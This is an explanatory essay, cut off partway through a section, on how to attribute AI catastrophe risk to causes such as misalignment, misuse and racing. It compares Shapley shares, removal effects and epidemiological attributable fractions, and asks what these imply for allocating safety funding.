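# Risk shares and marginal effects in deciding where AI safety effort should go

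## What it means to say that a cause accounts for part of the risk

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns catastrophes in which AI systems kill a very large number of people or permanently take control of the future away from humans. People in the field usually sort these dangers by cause. Misalignment, or alignment failure, means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misuse means that somebody deliberately uses a working system to cause harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. Racing means that companies or governments rush development and cut back on testing and safeguards because they fear that a rival will beat them.

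Suppose a funder believes that misalignment accounts for half the risk of an AI catastrophe. Some people would say that misalignment should get about half the money, because bigger dangers deserve bigger budgets. Others would say that the size of a danger doesn't determine how much to spend on it, and that the funder should ask how much risk the next grant would remove. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what "half the risk" means, which isn't obvious.

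Catastrophe risk is the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe over a stated period, given what people will probably do about it. An estimate of, say, 16% therefore already includes the effect of the expected safety work. A cause's risk share is the part of that total that an analyst attributes to it, and the shares of all the causes add up to the total.

Shares are easy to calculate when causes work separately. If one cause added 12 percentage points of risk and another added 4, and neither affected the other, their shares would be 75% and 25%, and removing either cause would reduce the risk by exactly its share. Real causes seldom work this way. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* points out that removing a cause listed in the Global Burden of Disease, a worldwide tally of death and illness by cause, would reduce the harm by exactly the tallied amount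 if all causes were independent, but they rarely are.

Racing between developers is a clear case of dependence. It is an amplifier, a cause that produces no catastrophe alone but makes other causes more dangerous. For example, a company in a hurry may release a system without properly checking what goals it has learned or how easily a criminal could exploit it.

### An example with three causes

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the alignment failure (A) pathway to catastrophe carries 4 points of risk without racing (R) and 12 with it, while the misuse (U) pathway carries 2 points without racing and 4 with it. The total risk depends on which causes are present.

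| Causes present | Alignment pathway | Misuse pathway | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or R alone | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| U | 0 | 2 | 2% |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4% |
| U and R | 0 | 4 | 4% |
| A and U | 4 | 2 | 6% |
| A and R | 12 | 0 | 12% |
| A, U and R | 12 | 4 | 16% |

The bottom row is the present situation. The table adds the 12% and 4% risks from the two pathways to get 16%, which is a slight simplification. If the risks were independent, the total would be 15.5%, because both could happen in the same world. At these risk levels, the difference is small enough to ignore.

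The removal effect of a cause is how far total risk would fall if that cause vanished completely and the others stayed. Without alignment failure, risk falls from 16% to 4%, a removal effect of 12 percentage points. Without racing, it falls to 6%, a removal effect of 10 points. Without misuse, it falls to 12%, a removal effect of 4 points. The three removal effects add up to 26 points, which is more than the total risk of 16%.

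The arithmetic is correct. Eight of the points on the alignment pathway exist only because alignment failure and racing occur together. Removing either one eliminates all eight, so they are counted twice in the sum. The same is true of two points on the misuse pathway. These 10 points, each counted twice, make up the entire surplus.

To make the shares add up to 16, we have to decide how to assign those 10 points, and the table does not settle this. One option is to name a single cause for each catastrophe, as a doctor does for each death on a death certificate. Every catastrophe in the example arrives by the alignment pathway or the misuse pathway, so alignment failure gets 12 points, misuse gets 4 and racing gets none. Another option is to attribute to racing everything that would not have happened without it. Racing then gets 10 points, alignment failure 4 and misuse 2. Racing therefore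 accounts for none of the risk under the first option and well over half of it under the second.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley share is a compromise between these extremes. It is named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players produce together. MathWorld's *Shapley Value* defines each player's share as the amount that player adds on joining the group, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. The same rule gives each cause a share of the risk if we treat the causes as players and the risk as what they produce together.

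To calculate the shares by hand, we start with no causes, add them one at a time, and record how much each raises the total. The three causes can be added in six orders. In the order A, U, R, alignment failure adds 4 points and misuse adds 2. Racing then amplifies both pathways and raises the total from 6 to 16, so it adds 10. If racing comes first, it adds nothing because there is nothing to amplify, but alignment failure then adds 12 and misuse adds 4.

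| Order of arrival | A adds | U adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, U, R | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| A, R, U | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| U, A, R | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| U, R, A | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| R, A, U | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| R, U, A | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **8** | **3** | **5** |

Every row adds up to 16, so the averages do too. The Shapley shares are 8 points for alignment failure (50%), 5 for racing (31%) and 3 for misuse (19%).

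In symbols, let v(S) be the risk when only the causes in the set S are present, and let n be the number of causes. The Shapley share of cause i is the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i added) − v(S)].

The fraction with the factorials is the chance that exactly the causes in S come before i in a random order. For alignment failure, the formula gives ⅓ × 4 + ⅙ × 4 + ⅙ × 12 + ⅓ × 12, which is 8 again.

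A shortcut also shows how the compromise works, by splitting each shared risk equally between its two causes. Alignment failure gets the 4 points it would carry alone plus half of the 8 it shares with racing. Misuse gets the 2 points it would carry alone plus half of the 2 it shares with racing. Racing would carry no risk alone, so it gets only the remaining halves, 4 points plus 1. Splitting equally is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that racing is responsible for half of the joint risk rather than a third.

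In this example the Shapley shares and the removal effects rank the causes in the same order (alignment failure, then racing, then misuse), but they differ in size. Ending racing would cut the risk by 10 points out of 16, or 62.5%, although its Shapley share is 31%. Someone who hears that racing accounts for 31% of the risk will probably suppose that ending it would cut the risk by 31%.

Epidemiologists have made these calculations for decades under other names. The population attributable fraction is the proportion of cases of a disease that would not occur if a risk factor were absent, which is a removal effect divided by the total. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) describe two further measures in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*. A sequential attributable fraction is the further fall in disease from removing one factor when certain others have already been removed.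 An average attributable fraction is the mean of these over all possible orders of removal, which is the Shapley calculation applied to removing factors instead of adding them. They also point out that "removal" means a comparison with a world in which the factor was always absent. For racing, that would be a world in which the race never began, and a treaty signed next year could achieve much less than that.

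The order matters just as much with real data. In *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009) examined seven risk factors for cardiovascular disease in an American health survey of 2,217 people aged 40 or over, 279 of whom had the disease. Old age accounted for 54% of the disease when they removed it first and 13% when they removed it last. Smoking accounted for 4% in one order and 21% in the reverse order. The seven simple fractions, each calculated as if the other factors did not exist, added up to 260%. Interaction explains only part of that excess, since the simple method also ignores that older people, for example, are more likely to have high blood pressure. Averaging over all 5,040 orders brought the sum down to 90%, with age at 31% and smoking at 11%.

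Rückinger and colleagues think the averages are the most plausible of these figures, and they certainly divide the total more neatly. But they also depend on which causes are listed. When the researchers dropped high blood pressure from the list, the average for age rose from 31% to 37%, though the disease itself had not changed. In the AI example, an analyst might treat racing as background and leave it off the list, which would raise alignment failure's share of the risk from 50% to 75%.

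### The objection that causes do not add up to 100%

Some epidemiologists think it is a mistake to divide risk into shares by cause. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, argued that the causes of health can't be made to sum to 100%, and that the scientific case against trying has been clear since the 1930s. For example, some people get lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos. Each of these cases counts fully toward both smoking's share and asbestos's share, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

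Her best example is a 1981 table in which the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated the causes of cancer deaths in the United States. The government had commissioned their study to help set priorities for its "War on Cancer". They attributed 30% of the deaths to tobacco, 35% to diet and 4% to occupation, and the best estimates for all the causes they listed add up to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that a neat balance sheet was inappropriate and hoped that nobody would add the figures up, but people did. When Peto published almost the same figures in 1985, he warned readers how to interpret them by including a total of "200 or more".

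Phenylketonuria is an even clearer example. This inherited disorder leads to intellectual disability only when a person has both a faulty gene and a diet containing phenylalanine, a common component of protein. The disability is therefore 100% genetic and 100% environmental. A Shapley calculation would assign 50% each to the gene and the diet. That division of the total is consistent, but it would mislead a doctor who took it to mean that changing the diet could prevent at most half the harm, when removing the dietary exposure prevents all of it.

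Krieger also warns against a statistical sense of "accounts for", in which it means explaining the differences between people or places. She cites the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who imagined a country where everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers there would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because everyone would smoke the same amount and only susceptibility would separate the sick from the healthy. A cause that is present everywhere explains no differences, however much harm it does. Likewise, if every AI developer were racing, a comparison between developers would miss racing as a cause.

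The objection is decisive against reading a share as a removal effect. When causes need each other, their removal effects add up to more than the total risk, so scaling them to sum to 100% misstates at least one of them. (When each cause could do the damage alone, the effects add up to less than the total, so Krieger's claim that the sum must exceed 100% is too strong as a general rule.) But Shapley shares don't assume that causes are separate. They include the interactions and divide them among the causes by a stated rule. As a result, a cause's share no longer corresponds to an amount of risk that would disappear if the cause were removed.

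### What a split is good for

One programme Krieger criticised ranks American counties by health, with weights of 40% for social and economic factors, 30% for behaviour, 20% for clinical care and 10% for the physical environment. Patrick Remington, who had helped to set the weights, replied in a letter to the same journal, *All models are wrong; Some are useful* (2017). The programme, County Health Rankings & Roadmaps, gave its own answer in *Is the County Health Rankings Model Right or Wrong?* (2019). It noted that critics had said the weights should sum to less than 100%, because nobody can measure every influence on health, and also that they should sum to more, because the influences interact. Either criticism could apply to a full model of what makes people healthy, but the programme denied that it had built one. It wanted a readable way to compile a ranking, and it held that the weights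 also give people one way to think about the factors' relative contributions and a useful start to local discussions.

That defence is fair but modest. County Health Rankings & Roadmaps has since adopted a new model with different categories, and now divides the total into 50% for social and economic factors, 25% for the physical environment and 25% for health infrastructure. The physical environment's share rose from 10% to 25% probably because the model changed, not because of a discovery about air and housing.

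A split can also summarize how much of a risk is understood. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, researchers have used the finding that the major known risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer to suggest that the other 75% remains unexplained. They had no intervention in mind. A rough division of AI risk could help a newcomer or a research planner in the same way.

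In *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions*, Frakt, Jha and Glied (2020) accept weights for ranking, as long as users admit that the weights express value judgements, but reject them for making policy. Besides the problem of interactions, they object that a split doesn't show how much anyone can change. Diet and exercise contribute to obesity, but many programmes have had little success in changing either. They also object that splits go out of date, because new remedies change which causes people blame. In the 1980s doctors could do little for people with AIDS, and analysts attributed the deaths entirely to behaviour. Once good tests and drugs existed, an AIDS death became at least partly a failure of the health system.

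A risk share describes how the present total divides among the causes on a list, under a particular rule for joint effects. It doesn't measure how difficult or expensive each cause would be to reduce. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* (Saracci and Vineis, 2007) makes this complaint about attributable fractions in general, which don't show whether anyone can prevent a cause, or whether the obstacle is technical, social, economic, psychological or ethical. In the example, racing has 5 of the 16 points whether or not anybody knows how to slow a race, and whether slowing it would take one company's decision or an agreement between governments. Misuse has only 3 points, but a cheap safeguard might remove most of them.

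Krieger would rather analysts estimate the effect of a specific change. She points to a study of New York City which estimated that, allowing for possible job losses, a minimum wage of $15 an hour would prevent between 2,800 and 5,500 early deaths, or 4% to 8% of the city's total. Most of the prevented deaths would have been in poorer neighbourhoods. The researchers did not need to decide what percentage of early deaths is due to low pay to make this estimate.

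## From removing a cause to changing it by a feasible amount

The New York study estimated the effect of something a government could do. Risk shares and removal effects don't measure the effect of a feasible action, because nobody can completely eliminate alignment failure or racing. Someone deciding where to spend money needs two further quantities.

One measure is the slope, which is how fast total risk falls as a cause weakens slightly from its present level. The other is the effect, per unit of cost, of a feasible intervention. A feasible intervention is a specific policy or research programme that some actor could carry out, and it has a cost, a chance of success and side effects.

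The slope helps to determine the marginal effect, which is how far total risk falls when somebody spends one more unit of effort, starting from the present situation. If the effort is measured in dollars, then:

fall in risk per dollar = (fall in risk per unit of the cause) × (units of the cause removed per dollar)

The slope describes the danger, but how many units a dollar removes depends on what people know how to do.

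### Three interventions at the same price

In the example with three causes, the alignment pathway carries 12 points of risk and the misuse pathway carries 4. Of these 16 points, 10 depend on racing.

Suppose a funder can afford one of three interventions that cost the same. An alignment research programme would cut the alignment pathway by 5%. A misuse policy, such as a rule requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, would cut the misuse pathway by 40%. An agreement between developers would cut the amplification from racing by 10%.

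| Cause | Shapley share (points) | Removal effect (points) | Fall in risk per 1% cut | Size of the cut | Fall in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment failure | 8 | 12 | 0.12 | 5% | 0.6 |
| Racing | 5 | 10 | 0.10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Misuse | 3 | 4 | 0.04 | 40% | 1.6 |

The interventions rank in the reverse order of the shares. A funder who followed the shares would choose the alignment programme and forgo a percentage point of risk reduction. These numbers are invented, and an alignment programme that cut the risk from its pathway by 20% would reduce total risk by 2.4 points, more than either alternative. The example shows only that a funder can't make the choice from the shares alone.

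The cuts in the table should already account for the chance of failure. For example, the 10% cut for the agreement might represent a 25% chance that the developers sign something that cuts the amplification by 40%, and no effect otherwise.

Side effects can matter even more. Suppose the misuse policy also kept outside researchers away from advanced models, and the lost research raised the risk from the alignment pathway by 10%. That would add 1.2 points of risk and leave a net gain of 0.4, less than the alignment programme achieves. The size of the alignment pathway matters even when a policy targets misuse, because a small percentage increase in a large risk can cancel a large percentage reduction in a small one.

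Some interventions also can't be divided into small steps. Half the money needed to negotiate an agreement may buy no agreement, so the next dollar would seem worthless on its own. In that case it makes more sense to divide the effect of the whole intervention by its total cost.

### How much better the work on the smaller cause must be

The point at which the misuse policy overtakes the alignment programme is easy to derive. Let *a* be the fraction of the alignment pathway that the programme removes, and *u* the fraction of the misuse pathway that the policy removes. The programme saves 12*a* points and the policy saves 4*u*. At equal cost, the policy is better whenever

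4*u* > 12*a*, or *u* > 3*a*.

The misuse policy therefore saves more than the alignment programme if the fraction it removes of its pathway is more than three times *a*, the fraction the programme removes of its own. If *a* is 5%, the policy has to remove more than 15%, and it removes 40%. The agreement saves 10 points times the fraction of the amplification it removes, so it saves more than the alignment programme if that fraction is more than 1.2 times *a*, or 6% here.

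The required ratio grows with the relative cost of the misuse policy. If the policy cost twice as much as the alignment programme, it would have to remove more than six times as large a fraction to give better value. In the example that means more than 30%, so the policy would still be better value.

The 3 in this calculation is the ratio of the two removal effects, 12 to 4. Using the Shapley shares, 8 and 3, would wrongly give a ratio of about 2.7. The error is larger for racing, where using the shares would require the agreement to remove 1.6 times as large a fraction as the alignment programme, when 1.2 times is enough. So multiplying the cuts by Shapley shares gives the wrong answer even when an analyst knows exactly how large a cut each intervention makes.

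### Small changes need not be proportional

The calculation so far assumes that cutting racing by 10% removes 10% of the harm it does, which may be false. The table below compares three ways total risk could depend on the level of racing, where 100% is the present level.

| Level of racing | Harm proportional to racing | Harm mostly from extreme haste | Harm mostly from any racing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
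| 100% | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 90% | 15.0 | 14.1 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The formulas for the three columns are 6 + 10*x*, 6 + 10*x*² and 6 + 10√*x*, where *x* is racing as a fraction of its present level.

The removal effect is 10 points in every column. The Shapley share is 5 points in every column, because it uses only the risks with racing fully present and fully absent. But an agreement that slows the race by 10% reduces risk by 1.0 point if harm is proportional, 1.9 if it comes mostly from extreme haste, and about 0.5 if it comes mostly from any racing at all. The agreement would be the best of the three interventions at 1.9 points and the worst at 0.5.

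Each curve assumes a different account of how racing causes harm. Developers may drop their most important tests only under extreme pressure, in which case a modest slowdown would restore them. Or a single rival may be enough to make every company cut corners, so that an agreement would achieve little until it covered nearly all of them. It would be hard to find out which account is right, because nobody can repeat the same race under different levels of pressure.

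A cause's marginal effect also changes when other causes change. If racing ended completely, the alignment pathway would contribute only 4 points of risk, and the 5% alignment programme would reduce risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.6.

### Ord's risk factors

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses removal to compare very different dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). The book is about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, but it also covers what Ord calls existential risk factors. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) defines a risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can make an existential catastrophe more likely. Racing between AI developers, like other amplifiers, fits this definition.

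Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) asked Ord to explain the idea in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He imagined pressing a button that guaranteed no war between great powers over the next century. He put the total existential risk for the century at one in six and guessed that the button would remove about a tenth of it, which is one in 60, or more than one percentage point. The risk from asteroids is far below 1%, yet Ord thought that people worried about existential risk tended to admire work on asteroids and to regard work on easing tension between the United States and China as somebody else's subject. The two can be compared by asking how much existential risk would disappear if each cause were removed.

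These contributions overlap, as the removal effects in the example do. Ord noted that a second button may do less once somebody has pressed the first.

The one-in-60 figure is a removal effect, and Ord doesn't treat it as the value of working for peace. He called the whole idea a "dangerous observation" because people could use it to justify whatever they already wanted to do. He warned that a risk factor may be very large but influenced by almost everything in society, so that any one person makes very little difference to it, and that people may not find work on it that is targeted enough. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of readers' notes on the book, cites a passage in which Ord asks about marginal effects, namely where an additional bundle of resources would most reduce total risk.

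His remarks on climate change follow the same pattern. He guessed that it contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor, mainly by straining governments and international relations. But he pointed out that one more marcher can hardly make much difference when a million people are already marching. He wanted to see more research on extreme warming, including whether people could survive it.

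*A critique of The Precipice*, written for a programme that trains critics, criticises Ord for devoting much of the book to estimating probabilities and hardly any to tractability (the fraction of a problem solved by a given proportional increase in resources). It accepts that tractability is hard to estimate, but argues that it plainly differs between some risks. Scientists understand biological threats fairly well, and the remaining obstacles are mostly concrete problems of engineering and regulation. By contrast, nobody has a precise account of how a catastrophe from unaligned AI would unfold, which could make it harder to prevent.

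This is a reasonable complaint, but how much it matters depends on how much the risks differ in size. The same critique compares a 1 in 6 risk from AI with a 1 in 100,000 risk from asteroids, which makes eliminating the AI risk worth roughly 17,000 times as much. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that many opportunities are a hundred times better than others. A hundredfold difference between opportunities would outweigh a threefold difference in size, but not a 17,000-fold one. Size alone can therefore settle some comparisons, but not the choice between misalignment and misuse when the dispute is over whether misalignment is three or ten times as large a danger.

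### A Shapley share is neither a ceiling nor a floor

Working on a cause can lower risk by more than the cause's Shapley share, although people naturally read the share as the maximum. Alignment failure has a share of 8 points, but removing it would lower the risk by 12, because this also removes the half of the joint risk that the Shapley calculation assigns to racing. Even an alignment programme that cut the alignment pathway by only 75% would lower the risk by 9 points, which is more than the share.

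A cause's share of the risk can also be much larger than the reduction in risk from removing it. This happens under overdetermination, when two or more causes would each be enough to produce the harm, so removing only one changes nothing.

Suppose two companies are about to release AI systems with the same hidden flaw, and the risk that the flaw leads to a catastrophe is 10% whether one or both release. If we add the companies one at a time, the first adds 10 percentage points of risk and the second adds none. Averaged over both orders, each company's Shapley share is 5 points. But persuading only one company to cancel its release would leave the risk at 10%, so a campaigner shouldn't read the share as the amount of risk that stopping one release would remove.

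Partial overdetermination has a similar effect. Suppose instead that each company has a 90% chance of going ahead, independently of the other. At least one release then happens 99% of the time, and total risk is 9.9%. Lowering one company's chance to 80% reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, to 9.8%. If the other company had already cancelled, the same change would reduce the risk from 9% to 8%, which is ten times as large a reduction.

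This example also shows that judging interventions one at a time can mislead. Stopping either company alone looks worthless, but stopping both lowers the risk by 10 points, so a funder who tested each campaign separately would reject both. The remedy is to include joint interventions among the options, such as a law that binds both companies, and to estimate the effect of each package as a whole.

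The removal effect, unlike the Shapley share, is the most that work affecting only one cause can reduce the risk, as long as weakening that cause never raises the risk. In the main example, a policy that affects only misuse could reduce the risk by at most 4 points. An alignment programme that cut its pathway by more than a third would reduce the risk by more than that, so it would be more effective than any such misuse policy of equal cost.

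### What attributable fractions assume

Epidemiologists have long argued about the gap between removing a cause and changing it by a feasible amount, mostly in connection with the population attributable fraction. This measure is the removal effect divided by the total. In *Population attributable fraction*, Mansournia and Altman (2018) write it as (O − E)/O, where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected without the exposure. Their example uses figures Richard Doll derived for lung cancer deaths in England and Wales around 1950. O was 11,189 and E was 1,875, so smoking had an attributable fraction of 83%.

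We can read that estimate as the benefit of ending smoking only if we make several assumptions. The estimate must be unbiased. Ending smoking must not change other risk factors, but people who stop smoking may also drink less. It also must not change how long people are exposed to other dangers, but someone who avoids lung cancer may live long enough to die of heart disease.

The fraction also assumes an intervention that eradicates the exposure. Mansournia and Altman consider this often unrealistic, since many people will keep smoking despite legal restrictions and programmes to help them quit. For partial changes they recommend the generalised impact fraction, the proportional reduction in cases if the exposure falls from its present level to a specified lower one. It has the same form, (O − E\*)/O, except that E\* is the number of cases expected at the new level.

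In Doll's figures, smoking accounted for 9,314 deaths beyond the 1,875 expected without it. Suppose a programme had persuaded half of all smokers to quit, light and heavy smokers alike. If their risk had fallen at once to that of people who never smoked, the programme would have prevented 4,657 deaths, an impact fraction of 42%. If the quitters had kept a third of their extra risk, the impact fraction would have been 28%, although the attributable fraction is 83% in both cases.

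In the AI example, racing has an attributable fraction of 62.5%, but the agreement that cuts racing's amplification by a tenth has an impact fraction of only 6.25%. The impact fraction is 3.75% for the alignment programme and 10% for the misuse policy. A funder needs these impact fractions, along with the costs.

In *Use and misuse of population attributable fractions*, Rockhill, Newman and Weinberg (1998) warned that errors in calculating and interpreting attributable fractions persisted despite many articles on the subject, and that in some settings the estimates were of doubtful value. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* cites them on the common confusion between excess and etiologic fractions. The excess fraction is the share of cases that would not have happened without the exposure, while the etiologic fraction also includes cases that the exposure helped cause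 in people who would have become ill anyway by another route.

Overdetermination creates this gap. If the flaw in the two-company example leads to a catastrophe, one company's system may well have caused the damage, even though the damage would still have happened if that company had cancelled its release. An investigator looking for the cause and a funder looking for something to change would therefore be right to give different answers.

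*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* argues that the idea of preventable disease has no clear meaning until somebody specifies an intervention, which goes further than asking for a smaller, more realistic change. Its main example is obesity, which could fall through better diet and more exercise, gene therapy, liposuction, or some disaster. These would have very different effects on how many people die, and the attributable fraction for obesity need not match any of those effects.

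Racing could also end in different ways. Governments might verify an agreement, one company might get so far ahead that the others give up, or a war might destroy the data centres. A table with a row for "no racing" treats these as the same event, but they would probably leave the world with very different levels of risk, and some might make it more dangerous.

A risk factor can also have a large attributable fraction just because it is defined broadly. The same article points out that an analyst could get an attributable fraction of 100% for breast cancer by treating being over 15 as a risk factor, but would learn nothing about how to prevent the disease. In a more realistic case, Saracci and Vineis used World Health Organization figures and found that pollutants accounted for 6.2% of deaths worldwide, while the "environment", defined more broadly to include eight classes of agents, accounted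 for 23.3%. The broader category has a larger share because it contains more things, each of which would need its own remedy, so it isn't almost four times as good a target. "Unsafe AI development" could likewise have an enormous risk share because it covers so much.

Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, describe attributable fractions as useful for identifying the best risk factors to target. That is fair if it means drawing up a list of candidates. If removing a cause entirely would have only a tiny effect, that cause can't justify much work, however cheap the remedy, and it helps to know this before designing a programme. But the fraction can't rank the remaining causes, because their remedies may differ in effectiveness and cost.

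### Lewontin's argument about variance

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a more general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). He criticized the practice of dividing up variance, a statistical measure of how widely individuals differ. Researchers might conclude, for example, that genes explain 60% of the variance in a trait and the environment explains the rest. Lewontin argued that such a division describes a particular population in its present circumstances and doesn't show how the trait would respond if somebody changed the genes or the environment.

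An invented example shows why. Seed A yields 10 sacks of grain per field in cool places and 20 in warm places. Seed B yields 20 in cool places and 10 in warm places. Farmers plant the two equally often.

If half the fields are cool and half are warm, both seeds average 15 sacks, so the choice of seed explains none of the variance by itself. If 90% of the fields are warm, seed A averages 19 sacks and seed B averages 11, and the choice of seed explains 64% of the variance, even though the seeds are the same. In either country, a farmer with a warm field would gain 10 sacks by switching from B to A.

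The statistician Oscar Kempthorne reached a similar conclusion in 1978. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, he held that dividing causation among several interacting factors is meaningless, both for understanding how the causes work and for judging what a realistic intervention would do.

One good reply from defenders of these methods is that strong interactions like the one between seed and climate may be uncommon. The philosopher Neven Sesardić argued along these lines in *Making Sense of Heritability* (2005). If causes add together, changing one has the same effect regardless of the others, and an estimate from one population is more likely to hold in another. This reply is weaker where people already expect interaction, as they do when they call racing an amplifier. Even when causes add together, a cause's share of the variance depends on how much that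 cause currently varies, and it doesn't measure the resources needed to change that cause.

The other reply is that a share of variance sometimes does predict the effect of a change. Animal breeders use heritability, the part of the variance that comes from genes whose effects add together, to predict the result of choosing which animals to breed. If the heritability of height is 0.4 and the chosen parents are on average 10 centimetres taller than the herd, their offspring should be about 4 centimetres taller than the herd would otherwise have been. But this works because theory connects heritability to one intervention, the selection of parents. A farmer couldn't use the same 0.4 to predict how much taller the animals would grow on better feed. To use a risk share as breeders use heritability, a funder would need a comparable theory connecting the share to the result of a particular grant.

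## The case for spending in proportion to risk

The best reason to take risk shares seriously when setting budgets is the theory behind what Ord calls the principle of proportionality. He holds in *The Precipice* that if several risks are equally tractable, or if we have no idea which is more tractable, the world as a whole should ideally fund work on each risk in proportion to its contribution to the total. Someone who thinks misalignment makes up half the risk should then want half the world's safety budget to go to it.

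The argument has four premises:

1. Solving a given fraction of a cause removes an amount of risk proportional to that cause's share.
2. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of resources brings the same additional progress.
3. A doubling solves the same fraction of every cause, or nobody has grounds to expect otherwise.
4. The person deciding controls the whole budget.

### From logarithmic returns to proportional budgets

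Let *s*ᵢ be the share of cause *i*, *x*ᵢ the spending on it, and *B* the total budget. Leaving out constants that don't affect the choice, the planner wants to maximise

*s*₁ log *x*₁ + *s*₂ log *x*₂ + … + *s*ₙ log *x*ₙ

while the spending adds up to *B*. The slope of log *x* is 1/*x*, so an extra dollar for cause *i* is worth *s*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. At the best division this value must be the same for every cause, because otherwise the planner could remove more risk by moving a dollar from a low value to a high one. Call the common value λ. Then *x*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ/λ, and since the shares add up to 1 and the spending adds up to *B*, λ must be 1/*B*. So

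*x*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ × *B*.

The Shapley shares in the example with three causes were 50% for alignment failure, 31.25% for racing and 18.75% for misuse. Spending in proportion to these shares would split a budget of $100 million into $50 million, $31.25 million and $18.75 million. Moving $1 million from misuse to alignment would then gain 0.99 units of progress (50 × ln(51/50)) and lose 1.03 (18.75 × ln(18.75/17.75)).

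The premise about shares holds only for separate causes, as asteroids and pandemics roughly are. Weighting by removal effects (12, 10 and 4 points) would give the causes about $46 million, $38 million and $15 million. Even these weights are approximate, because progress on one cause changes the value of progress on the others. The examples below use the Shapley shares and treat the causes as separate, except where they explicitly use removal effects.

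### Why returns might be logarithmic

Ord credits the principle to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who defended logarithmic returns in a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Cotton-Barratt begins with a single problem of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor. In his model, the problem is solved when total spending reaches a threshold, *D*, and spending achieves nothing before that.

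If we knew *D*, we would either spend that much or not bother. For many research problems, though, we don't know *D* even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, has more than about a 30% chance of containing *D*. Someone that uncertain has little reason to think *D* is more likely to fall in one doubling than in the next. If *x* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *y* the highest, and every doubling between them is equally likely to contain *D*, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

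log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Suppose solving the problem could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion. That range spans four tenfold increases in spending, so each has a 25% chance of bringing success, and each doubling has about a 7.5% chance. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds the same chance of success as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. An extra $1 million adds about one percentage point when the total is $10 million, but only a tenth of a point when the total is $100 million.

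If people have already spent $100 million without success, we can rule out the easier half of the range, which raises the next $1 million's chance of solving the problem from 0.1% to about 0.2%. But the chance still depends mainly on 1/*z*, where *z* is the amount already spent. Cotton-Barratt gets the same pattern from the Pareto distribution, which suits someone with no information about the scale of the problem.

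Some interventions, such as an agreement between developers, can't be divided into small steps. But if nobody knows how much money the agreement needs, every dollar still adds some chance of reaching the required amount.

The model fails when we know more about a problem than it assumes. If part of a project is routine and expensive, the first doublings of its budget achieve nothing. Nobody could have vaccinated the world against Covid by raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million. If a slow but reliable method exists, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches the cost of that method. The simple version of the model also leaves out the possibility that a problem can't be solved.

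Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field's actual returns, as well as its expected returns, can be logarithmic. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and that all thirty are equally valuable. The three groups then cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, so each equal gain costs ten times as much as the one before.

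He assumes here that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If one method turned out to matter more than everything else in alignment, this model would be wrong for the field and the single-problem model would fit better.

The result is fairly robust to how researchers choose problems. Cotton-Barratt tried a case in which researchers work on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of about 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

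The historical evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive but not strong. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, but the early discovery of the easy drugs may be only part of the reason. Cotton-Barratt calls logarithmic returns a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, and he expects the approximation to fail near the beginning and end of a field.

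He offered proportional allocation only as a conjecture, for a field where we know how valuable each problem is but not how difficult it is. Critics of *The Precipice* complained that Ord turned this into a principle without justifying it. The derivation above justifies the principle for someone dividing a budget once, so only the premises remain open to dispute.

### If returns diminish more slowly

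Under logarithmic returns, doubling the money spent on a cause halves the value of the next dollar. Isoelastic returns are more general, because each doubling can lower that value by any fixed percentage. The value of the next dollar is then *s*/*x*^η, where the exponent η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Logarithmic returns are the case η = 1.

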